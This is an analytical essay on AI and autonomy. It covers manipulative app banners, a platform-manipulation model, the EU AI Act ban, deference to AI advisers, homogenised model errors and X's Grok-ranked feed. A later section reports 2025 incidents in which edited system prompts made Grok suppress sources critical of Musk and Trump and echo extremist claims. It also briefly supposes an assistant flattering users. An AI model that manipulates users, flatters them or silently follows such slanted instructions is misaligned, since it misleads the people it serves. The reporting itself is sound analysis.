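Suppose the company wants its customers to eat better. The banner promotes the most popular healthy dish, a lentil soup, and Marta orders it for fear of missing out. The banner may still be manipulative even though the soup benefits her. Susser and colleagues counted the articles about alcohol as manipulation although they helped the drinker, and Klenk told the Rathenau Instituut that negligence is always a failing on the manipulator's part. Noggle could say that Marta's worry is still misplaced, even if the soup is good for her. Anne Barnhill, who holds a similar view, might not call the banner manipulative, because she adds that the fault must typically work against the person's own interests.

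An act can be manipulative without being wrong overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but it would have been better to find another way. The same goes for the soup, though with much less at stake.

Perhaps nobody chose the banner. Companies run A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different customers and compare the results, and some software can install the winning version automatically. If a test like this settled on the banner, nobody may have intended, or even known, that it works by making people anxious. Susser and colleagues require an intention, so they couldn't call this manipulation, and Noggle's 1996 account has the same difficulty. Klenk's account covers it, because the banner's function is to sell food and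 the test didn't select it for the reasons it gives anyone. Sunstein's wording doesn't mention intention either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that traces the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. That seems fair to companies, since anyone who sets up a test that counts only sales should expect it to keep whatever sells.

Finally, suppose that a billion people see the banner. None of these definitions depends on how many people are influenced, so scale alone can't make an innocent banner manipulative. Susser and colleagues worry more about targeting. A banner that is the same for everyone can exploit only a common weakness, whereas banners fitted to each person's weakness would be harder to resist and notice. But scale does increase the total harm that a manipulative banner does and the power of the company that controls it. It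 also weakens Levy's defence. Once enough people order the burger because of the banner, its popularity is no longer a sign of its quality.

### When more data leaves users worse off

A platform that knows what tempts people could use that knowledge to serve or exploit them. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical model in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* to work out when a platform would do each. They use "behavioural manipulation" only for influence that makes users worse off, so the lentil soup wouldn't count.

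In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets a price. Each product is either good (worth 1 to the user) or bad (worth 0). She can't see which it is, but she can learn from using it. Only bad products produce bad news, which arrives at a rate γ, so a single piece of it proves that the product is bad. However, some bad products are *glossy* at first, meaning that something about them hides their faults. Acemoglu and colleagues mention mobile games such as Candy Crush, which attract players with sophisticated graphics and often let them succeed early on. Gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average.

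The user begins with some probability μ that a product is good and updates it by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. While she uses the product and no bad news arrives, μ rises at the rate

μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ

where λ is the probability that the product, if it is bad, is still glossy. The factor (1 − λ) is there because a lack of bad news is reassuring only if a bad product would have produced some. If she were certain that any bad product was still glossy, λ would be 1 and she would learn nothing. The platform always charges μ, which is the most she will pay.

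Without big data, the platform knows no more than the user does. It offers the product she rates highest and switches to the next highest whenever bad news arrives. Because the price matches the true odds, she breaks even on average. With big data, the platform can tell from the behaviour of similar users which products are initially glossy. She doesn't realise this, so she infers nothing from its offers.

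For example, suppose she gives every product a 50% chance of being good, and half of the bad ones start out glossy. If the platform knows a product isn't glossy, the chance it is good rises to two in three, so she initially pays 0.50 for something worth 0.67 on average. A glossy product is worth nothing, but she will pay 0.50 for it too, and more as time passes without bad news. If the gloss never wore off, the price would climb towards 0.67.

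If gloss wears off quickly, bad news soon ends sales of a glossy product. The platform then does better by steering her to products that aren't glossy, so its data helps her. If gloss lasts, her confidence and the price keep rising, so the platform can earn more from glossy products and its data harms her. The platform gains in both cases. When gloss lasts, adding more products can harm her even more, at least if she rates them about equally and there are already enough of them. In the example above, the chance that at least one product is glossy is 68% with four products and 94% with ten.

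Marta will find out tonight whether the burger is any good, so the app can't make a bad one sound good for long. In the model, a well-informed app therefore has a reason to steer her away from bad burgers. The model is much less reassuring about what a takeaway four nights a week does to her health or her savings, because she may not discover those effects for years.

The harm depends on users not understanding what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a fully rational user could treat any departure from her top-rated product as a sign of manipulation, which would leave the platform unable to use its data. They therefore suggest greater transparency and consumer education, along with limits on data collection and more competition. Their result concerns platforms' incentives, and measuring how often real platforms manipulate users would take different evidence.

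### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that breach it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A practice breaches the ban only if it meets several conditions at once.

First, somebody must put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. A banner that only counts the day's orders might not involve an AI system, but one that a learning system chooses for each customer probably does.

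The system must also deploy either subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Marta can see the banner, so it isn't subliminal, and it isn't deceptive if the burger is popular. Whether it is purposefully manipulative is debatable. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 associate such techniques with exploiting people's biases in ways that undermine their autonomy. They also state that an AI system can learn to manipulate people without its provider intending this, which matters here because the banner emerged from an A/B test.

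Next, the technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. It seems doubtful that the prompt does this, since Marta can still reach the rest of the menu with one tap. The impairment must also cause a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. If the prompt did impair Marta's ability to decide, this would be easy to show, because she would have ordered the fish without it.

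The clearest reason the banner falls outside the ban is that the resulting decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble refers to sufficiently important effects on people's health or finances, and one unwanted burger has no such effect. It also states that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Commission's guidelines take account of scale, cumulative effects and the vulnerability of the people affected, but even a billion mild disappointments don't obviously add up to significant harm. An app that identified customers with an eating disorder and timed its prompts to their binges would be much more likely to fall under the ban.

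Because of the harm requirement, a banner could count as manipulation on every philosophical account above and still be legal under this article. Other laws cover some of these cases. EU consumer law, for instance, prohibits companies from misleading customers about their products, so the app couldn't invent the burger's popularity.

### Manipulation without replacement, and replacement without manipulation

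Even if the banner manipulates Marta, it doesn't fully replace her judgement. The company chose popularity as the criterion, she didn't ask for the suggestion, and she can see the banner but not how the app selected it. But her own reasons still affect what she orders, since she would have ignored the banner if the burger had cost sixty dollars or contained something she was allergic to.

Manipulation can leave a person's judgement even more intact than that. Suppose some of Marta's friends want her to vote against the swimming pool loan, so they secretly arrange for her to come across an accurate article about the tax. Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation, for the same reason as with the articles about alcohol. Yet Marta reads the article carefully, compares the figures with her father's pension and votes no. She would have voted yes if the tax had been lower. *Autonomy and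 online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated "while being fully personally autonomous".

An app can also take over a person's decisions without manipulating them. Marta might get tired of choosing dinner and ask the app to order for her every evening. The company publishes its criteria, designs the service to find meals that its customers have good reason to want, and sends an honest explanation with each order, though Marta never reads it. It hides nothing, plays no tricks, puts no pressure on her and gives her every opportunity to reflect. None of these accounts gives any reason to call this manipulation. But the company's criteria now determine what she eats, and if she decided that she ought to give up meat, the app would keep ordering burgers until she thought to tell it.

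## Following a more reliable adviser: epistemic autonomy and deference

Some AI systems may judge better than their users do, and anyone who wants true beliefs then has a good reason to let a system's conclusions replace their own. This complicates the warning about AI, which depends on the assumption that people lose something when that happens.

Suppose Marta's vote on the swimming pool depends on one factual question, whether the new pool will sell enough tickets to cover its running costs. She has kept a record of her answers to questions like this, and she gets 60% of them right. An AI adviser gets 80% right. It isn't obvious why she should keep thinking about ticket sales at all.

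### Letting an authority's view replace one's own

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential account of when people should accept an authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how "subjecting one's will to that of another" can be justified. He answers that authorities should serve the people under them. An authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves.

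Raz thinks that such a directive *preempts* some of a person's other reasons, which means that it replaces them rather than being added to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that preemption can be limited in scope. A manager's instruction might preempt an employee's view that another method would be quicker, but not the objection that the work is dangerous.

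Linda Zagzebski extended this account from action to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Baril's review of the book, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, explains that for Zagzebski an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" on the subject. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had just as much reason to believe that. On her view, I am justified in deferring if I conscientiously judge that the beliefs I get this way will survive my later reflection better than those I would form by myself.

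Zagzebski even counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an AI adviser could presumably be one too. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that language models form no beliefs and only continue text in statistically likely ways. Even if this is true, a source can be reliable without having beliefs, as a thermometer is when it measures the temperature more accurately than Marta can by feel.

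If Marta followed Zagzebski's advice, she would take her conclusion about the pool from the adviser and no longer base it on her own reasons about ticket sales. This very nearly amounts to replacing her judgement, but Zagzebski considers it compatible with autonomy because Marta's own reasoning led her to trust the adviser.

The main argument for always deferring to a more reliable adviser is about track records. Lackey (2018) quotes Raz's version in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose Marta makes up her own mind first and then gives the adviser's answer some extra weight. She does as well as the adviser on questions where she ends up agreeing with it, and worse where she still overrules it. If her mistakes and the adviser's are independent, the two will disagree on 44 of every 100 questions and the adviser will be right on 32 of those, so she can match its score only by never overruling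 it.

Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which rats outperform people. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest, people tend to predict green about 75% of the time, which makes them right on about 62% of trials. Rats predict green every time and are right on 75%.

Still, on the same figures, Marta's opinion has some use. She and the adviser are right 86% of the time when they agree, but the adviser is right only 73% of the time when they disagree. Whether they agree should therefore affect how sure she is, though her opinion should never change her answer. She would lose that information if she set her own reasons aside completely.

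Grundmann, who defends preemption in *Preemptive Authority*, would reply that an expert has normally considered the layperson's evidence already, so a layperson who adds it again counts it twice. That is a good reply if the adviser knows everything Marta knows about the pool. But then their mistakes probably aren't independent, and her agreement is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

### Noticing when the authority goes wrong

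Lackey objects that preemption leaves people with no way to notice an authority's mistakes. In her example, a trusted pastor tells a churchgoer that women are morally inferior to men. The claim is outrageous given everything else the churchgoer knows about men and women, but preemption forbids weighing that evidence. It does not help to require that trust survive a person's own reflection. Cult members may reflect conscientiously and still trust their leaders, because the leaders taught them how to reflect. Koralus similarly worries about AI advice that shapes the standards people use to judge it.

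Lackey also thinks the track-record argument fails on its own terms. Marta could follow the adviser every time without discarding her own evidence, by treating its answer as very strong evidence that always outweighs hers. She could also do better than the adviser by following it except when she knows it is wrong. If she caught five of the twenty mistakes it makes in every hundred answers, and never overruled it when it was right, she would score 85%. To catch those mistakes, she has to keep using her own evidence.

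Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisers, as a jury does when it hears expert witnesses for both sides and weighs what they say. An expert in this role has to explain things and answer questions. People who weigh advice are also better off if they later lose faith in the expert, because someone who has deferred for years may have gathered hardly any evidence of their own.

Grundmann answers that preempted reasons don't disappear. People shouldn't use them, but those reasons can still make a claim feel false, just as an optical illusion persists after someone has explained it. He adds that the feeling is a poor guide. Most people find it absurd, for instance, that lengthening a rope fitted tightly round the equator by 12 metres would let it hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, but it's true. So a layperson shouldn't reject an expert's claim just because it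 seems outrageous. They may reject it if they have evidence the expert hasn't considered, or reasons from outside the expert's domain. For example, a doctor with a brain scan can't overrule a patient who reports pain.

This reply works for some mistakes. Marta could reject the forecast if she knew that a gym with its own pool was about to open across the road and the adviser had no information about it. But the reply doesn't help much with routine errors in the adviser's own field. If the adviser always overestimated ticket sales by 15%, none of its forecasts would sound outrageous, and Grundmann would tell Marta to ignore her hunch that they were a bit high. To find the error, she would have to compare past forecasts with actual sales or ask somebody else.

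Placani (2021) doubts that people can generally know whether an authority meets Raz's conditions. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI may make this harder. A human expert hesitates, gets flustered or makes an obvious slip, but an AI system may give no such signs. Its good record can also make people think that it has already taken their own reasons into account. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that search engines returned documents and left people to judge them, while a chatbot's single fluent answer makes checking optional.

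The authority might also be reliable but not on Marta's side. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey later raised the problem of experts who prey on the people who trust them. Hexsel replies that a narrower version of preemption, which allows disagreement in a limited range of cases, doesn't leave people at the mercy of such experts. An AI adviser could pose the same danger if its operator had invested in the company building the pool. Marta would get no warning of this from a record compiled before the operator invested.

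### Self-reliance and responsible dependence

Whether deference threatens epistemic autonomy depends on what autonomy requires. On one view, it requires people to reach their own conclusions from their own evidence, which hardly anyone could always do. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts.

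On the other view, autonomous people manage their dependence responsibly by deciding whom to rely on, for what, and when to stop. Marta does this if she checks the adviser's record, uses it only to forecast ticket sales, and watches for signs that it has got worse.

Lange offers a usable set of rules for this. A person should withhold or reconsider deference if:

- the question lies outside the area in which somebody has tested the system;
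- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees; or
- the person has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, they should defer. Lange presents this as an alternative to preemption, because the system's answer adds to the person's own reasons and doesn't replace them. In practice, it is close to Grundmann's position, which also drops preemption when the question is outside the expert's field or the layperson has new evidence. Both would let Marta defer about ticket sales on an ordinary day but require her to stay alert. However, Lange thought in 2025 few AI systems met the requirements for this kind of trust.

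The system's design can make Marta's task easier. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to state when their conclusions would no longer hold. If the adviser told her that the pool would cover its costs as long as at least three hundred people a day came, she could find out how many people used the old one.

The warning about AI depends only on this second kind of autonomy. If it assumed that people should be self-reliant, it would apply equally to relying on pharmacists and encyclopedias. The warning is about things that stop people from managing their dependence, such as criteria they can't see, a lack of other advisers to compare, and a loss of the practice they would need to recognise bad advice.

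The case for self-reliance is stronger on questions of value. Baril suggests that reaching one's own moral and religious beliefs, and understanding the reasons for them, may be an important part of living well. Raz allows for something similar by limiting authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Whether the pool will cover its costs is plausibly such a matter. How much of her father's pension Marta should be willing to spend on other people's children is much less clearly one, and it is hard to say what it would mean for an adviser to be right about that 80% of the time.

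### When everyone follows the same adviser

The case for deference so far concerns one person. But a group can do worse even when each member does better, which gives some support to Koralus's claim that societies correct their errors through decentralised learning.

If 1,001 people vote on the pool, each has a 60% chance of answering the question about running costs correctly, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority gets it wrong is less than one in ten billion. This is an instance of the *jury theorem* that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The majority is so reliable because individual mistakes largely cancel out, while the voters' slight tendency to be right adds up.

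Now suppose they all have access to the adviser that is right 80% of the time. Each becomes more accurate by 20 percentage points by following it. But if everyone follows it, the town has only one opinion, and the majority is right only 80% of the time.

The damage begins long before everyone defers. Let *d* be the share of people who follow the adviser. When it errs, all of them are wrong, and the expected share of correct votes is

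(1 − *d*) × 0.6

This falls below one half once *d* exceeds one sixth, or about 167 people. When the adviser is right, its followers add to a majority that was nearly certain to be right without them.

| People who follow the adviser | Average person is right | Majority is right when the adviser errs | Majority is right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | almost always | almost always |
| 100 | 62% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
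| 167 | 63% | 50% | 90% |
| 200 | 64% | 8% | 82% |
| 250 | 65% | almost never | 80% |
| 1,001 | 80% | never | 80% |

With 250 followers, the average person's accuracy has risen by only five percentage points, and the majority's has already fallen by about twenty. Marta would have no reason to notice that fall, since the adviser has made her more accurate.

If each person has a probability *p* of being right without help, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2*p*). At 75% accuracy, a third of the town could defer before an error by the adviser was likely to swing the vote. At 55%, the threshold falls to one person in eleven. So if reliance on AI also made people slightly worse at thinking for themselves, the adviser's error could swing the vote with fewer people deferring.

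These results assume a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, equally competent voters, and followers who copy the adviser without checking. They also assume that everyone else is equally accurate whether or not the adviser errs. That may be too optimistic, because questions the adviser gets wrong may be harder for people too.

Independence is the most important assumption, and real voters don't satisfy it. They read the same newspapers and share the same prejudices. Suppose that on seven questions in ten each person has a 75% chance of being right, but on the other three a common misconception cuts this to 25%. The average person is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is now right only 70% of the time, because it is almost always wrong when the misconception applies. In this town, the majority's accuracy would rise from 70% to 80% if everyone deferred to the adviser.

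Having several advisers also helps. If the town divided evenly among three advisers, each right 80% of the time and with independent errors, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. With five, this would rise to about 94%. But if more than half the town followed one adviser, its answer would always win, and the majority would be right only 80% of the time.

The calculation applies only where a group combines people's opinions, as in elections, juries and much of science. It gives Marta no reason to distrust her pharmacist. It doesn't even require her to ignore the adviser in private, since the town could collect everyone's own answer before showing them the forecast, then count the forecast separately.

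### Are people's ideas becoming more alike?

How much AI adds to this problem depends on whether it makes people more likely to share the same errors than they already are. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review research from linguistics, cognitive science and computer science, and conclude that language models risk standardising language and reasoning. They attribute this risk to models reproducing the dominant patterns in their training data and to more and more people using the same models.

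Some of the clearest evidence comes from creative work. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories and offered some of the writers ideas from GPT-4. Readers tended to rate the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. As in the town example, each person gains but the group loses variety.

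Switching to a different model may not restore the variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Researchers are still working out how general this is. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of conformity in the answers of 105 models, cites both Jiang's paper and another that re-evaluates the evidence for such homogeneity.

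Shared mistakes matter more to the voting problem than shared metaphors do. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The voting calculation depends on how often models get the same questions wrong, rather than on the 60% figure, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. Still, the finding makes it doubtful that three popular assistants would count as three independent advisers.

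Marchal and colleagues worry that agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives could make knowledge more uniform, but also that personalised agents could trap each user in a separate silo. Personalisation might make users' errors less alike, for example if an assistant flattered each user's existing opinions. That would do less harm to the majority than one shared error, although each user would be worse informed.

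Taken together, these studies give good evidence that AI can make people's creative work more alike, and that models resemble one another. There is much less evidence that AI makes people hold the same false beliefs. A story isn't right or wrong, and two people who both compare time to a river may vote differently on a pool. A better test would give many people the same factual questions, with and without AI, and measure how often they went wrong together. (Whether people follow a wrong answer from AI is a separate question, which other experiments address.)

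### Is the adviser part of Marta's mind?

Someone who accepts Clark and Chalmers's view of the notebook might say that Marta doesn't defer to an assistant she uses all day any more than she defers to her own memory. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go further and argue that AI increasingly shapes attention and reasoning from within, so designers should treat it as part of the self rather than as an outside agent to control. They draw on the biologist Michael Levin, who thinks the boundaries of a living system can expand or contract depending on what it is connected to.

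Konigsberg replies, following the philosopher Richard Heersmink, that how well a tool becomes part of someone's thinking depends on several things. AI does well on some, such as trust and a two-way flow of information, but badly on transparency, because users can't see how it reached its answer. The lack of transparency isn't decisive, since Marta can't see how her own memory works either.

A better reply is that the company that runs the assistant decides what it prioritises and can change this overnight for every user. Nobody can do that to Marta's memory. Her parents and teachers gave her standards she didn't choose, but they can't change them overnight, let alone change a million other people's at the same time. If the assistant is part of her mind, the company's power over it is more alarming, because an update would change how she thinks and not just a product she uses. Gutoreva and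 colleagues, who share some of this concern, warn against AI "oracles" that centralise knowledge, and want AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources.

The reply about control would be much weaker if Marta ran the assistant on her own computer, set its instructions herself, and could refuse any update. She would still be subject to the same errors as everyone else in town who had downloaded the model.

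## X's AI-ranked feed and its effect on political opinion

Marta can't refuse an update to her social media feed the way she could refuse one to an assistant on her own computer. X, formerly Twitter, gives users a "For you" feed by default, in which software ranks posts from strangers alongside posts from accounts they follow. Elon Musk, who owns X, has said that this software has been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today. The software uses a model adapted from Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. The best evidence of how X's feed affects political opinions comes from an experiment in 2023, before X began ranking posts with Grok.

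### How X ranks posts

X (2026) explains the process in the documentation for its published code. When Marta opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts she follows. To find others, a model turns her history on X into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match hers. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts she has blocked.

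Next comes the Grok-based transformer. (A transformer is the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots.) Its input includes what Marta has liked, replied to and shared. For each candidate post, it predicts the probability that she will take each of many actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, following its author or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

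score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes, replies and shares have positive weights in a post's score, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

In an imaginary example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 10 and tapping "not interested" has a weight of −40. Either of two posts about the swimming pool could rank first in Marta's feed.

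| Post | Like | Reply | Not interested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table of what the pool would cost each household | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.12 |
| An angry post accusing the council of robbing pensioners | 4% | 6% | 0.6% | 0.04 + 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.40 |

The angry post scores much higher than the cost table because Marta might well reply to argue with it, even though she is less likely to like it and three times as likely to tap "not interested". If X cut the weight on replies from 10 to 2 and Marta's likely reactions stayed the same, the cost table would score 0.04 and the angry post −0.08, so the cost table would come first.

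The real weights also favour replies. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code that X published in August 2026, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The weights apply to the predicted chance that a particular user will report the post, not to the number of people who already have, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly affect the score without a very large weight. The system then adjusts the total, for instance by multiplying the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and marking down repeated posts by the same author.

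Marta's behaviour therefore helps determine the probabilities, but X determines how much each one counts. Her behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what she wants, since she may reply to a post because it annoys her. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a Stanford-led study found that the feed treats outrage as a sign of interest.

### What the published code reveals and leaves out

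X first published ranking code in 2023 but did not keep it up to date. It released the Grok-based system in January 2026 and a much fuller version, including the weights, in August, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders can now see some of X's criteria change. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, while the weight on a like had reached 0.708.

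The code also reveals policies that X hadn't announced. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) describes a spam filter that can cut a reply's ranking score to zero. The filter skips accounts with grey badges, which X gives to governments and officials, and it doesn't check replies in threads started by people with fewer than 1,000 followers.

But X withheld the instructions for the language model in that filter, saying that publishing them would help people game the system. It also released only a smaller version of the ranking model than the one the live feed uses. Onyx Digital Intelligence adds that outsiders can't confirm that the published code matches what X runs.

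These gaps make political bias hard to detect. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's posts. A learned model could favour one party even if no line of its code mentions politics. If conservative posts drew more replies, for example, the model might learn to predict more replies to them, and they would rise in the feed. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to compare what people see with and without the algorithm.

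### The 2023 experiment

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, made that comparison without X's cooperation and also measured the feed's effect on people's opinions. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 completed the study. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% were using a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first.

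The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About 85% said afterwards that they had done so always or most of the time. The researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on among people who began on the chronological feed, and of turning it off among those who began on the algorithmic feed.

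| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |

All three effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. The estimates are rough. The true effect on priorities could plausibly be from 0.7 to 8.7 percentage points, and the effect on views of the Trump investigations from 0.8 to 10.2. On an index combining all the policy and current-events questions, people who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average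 person who switched was more conservative than about 55% of those who didn't.

Neither change affected which party people identified with or their *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

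The 4.7% figure measures people's policy priorities, not their votes, although the commentary *Notable links* (2026) argues that it is "more than enough to swing an election". A person can worry more about inflation without changing parties. The figure also applies to people who had been using the chronological feed, who were a minority. The feed could still affect close elections, since some independents might vote differently if they cared more about immigration, but the experiment didn't find such an effect.

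### Why turning the algorithm off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Several hundred participants used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The feeds differed more in their sources. Political activists' posts made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of the chronological one, while news organisations' posts made up 11.3% and 26.7% respectively.

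People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow different accounts. By the end of the summer, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. They were especially likely to add conservative activists. If they had then gone back to the chronological feed, they would still have seen posts from the accounts they had added. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

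This could explain why turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Someone who has used it for years has already followed many of the accounts it recommends and keeps reading them.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers never turned the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, so they didn't directly observe whether the new opinions persisted. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey missed. For instance, they might want more control over what they read and react differently when they lose it.

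New follows may not account for the whole shift either. The share of people who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable rose by 5.5 percentage points, but the share who followed any conservative account rose by only 3.7. Both estimates are rough, and people who already followed a conservative account may have added others. Still, some of the effect probably came from the posts the algorithm showed people, whether or not they followed the accounts that posted them.

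### Facebook, Instagram and a reranked feed

The result from X changes how one should interpret an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, moved thousands of randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. In related experiments, removing reshared posts and reducing posts from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on opinions.

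These findings are weaker evidence than they seemed that feed algorithms matter little for politics. The chronological-feed experiment tested only what happens when people lose an algorithm they have been using, and on X that had no effect either. Meta's algorithm might have influenced its users years earlier, or never influenced them much. Finding out which would take an experiment that turned the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it. Meta also made emergency changes to its feed around the election to reduce misinformation, so the researchers may not have been testing its usual algorithm.

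In an experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues left the algorithm on and used a browser extension to move certain posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,200 volunteers. The posts expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic measures. After ten days, people who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

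Affective polarisation can therefore change within days, even though it didn't in the 2023 experiment. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of hostile content directly, whereas switching between X's two feeds changed many things at once. Their result also shows that people who already use an algorithmic feed still respond to changes in it, so changing what an algorithm promotes may have more effect than letting people turn it off.

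All these experiments were run before X began ranking posts with Grok. The 2023 algorithm used a broadly similar formula, which weighted the predicted probability of each reaction, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explained at the time. But X has since replaced the model and changed the weights, so the size and direction of the political effect may be different now. A conservative tilt also need not reflect Musk's politics, because Gauthier and colleagues cite research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

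### What changed instructions did to Grok

Grok also answers users' questions directly, and its operator can change those answers much faster than a feed can change opinions, as three episodes in 2025 showed.

In February, users discovered a line in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. It directed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

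In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed an update that was live for 16 hours. The update restored old instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts.

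These episodes show that a few lines of text can alter what a chatbot tells everyone who uses it, but not whether Grok changed anybody's beliefs. According to xAI, a single employee made the February change. The failures in May and July were so blatant that users noticed quickly. The February instruction is more worrying, because an answer that leaves out certain sources looks like any other answer. Users found the instruction because they could get Grok to display it. They would have had much less chance of spotting a similar change to the feed, where everyone sees different posts.

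### Ordinary influence or replacement?

X's feed has several features that critics of central control worry about. One company sets the ranking weights for everybody, most people get the algorithmic feed without asking for it, and users can't tell which posts they missed or why. But these features don't show that the feed replaces users' judgement, which depends on whether their conclusions still respond to their own reasons.

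The 2023 experiment suggests that most people still used their own judgement. Seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed raised the share who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable by about one person in eighteen. Those who changed their minds seem to have been mainly people who already had some sympathy for conservative arguments, and they didn't change parties. This isn't conclusive, since Democrats may have held firm partly because conservative material made up only 9.3% of the political posts in their feeds, even with the algorithm on. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people were weighing what they read against what they already believed.

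The size of this effect looks ordinary, similar to the influence a partisan newspaper might have on its daily readers. A newspaper can also make its readers worry more about crime by printing more stories about it. But a newspaper's slant is easier to notice than one spread across posts from hundreds of accounts.

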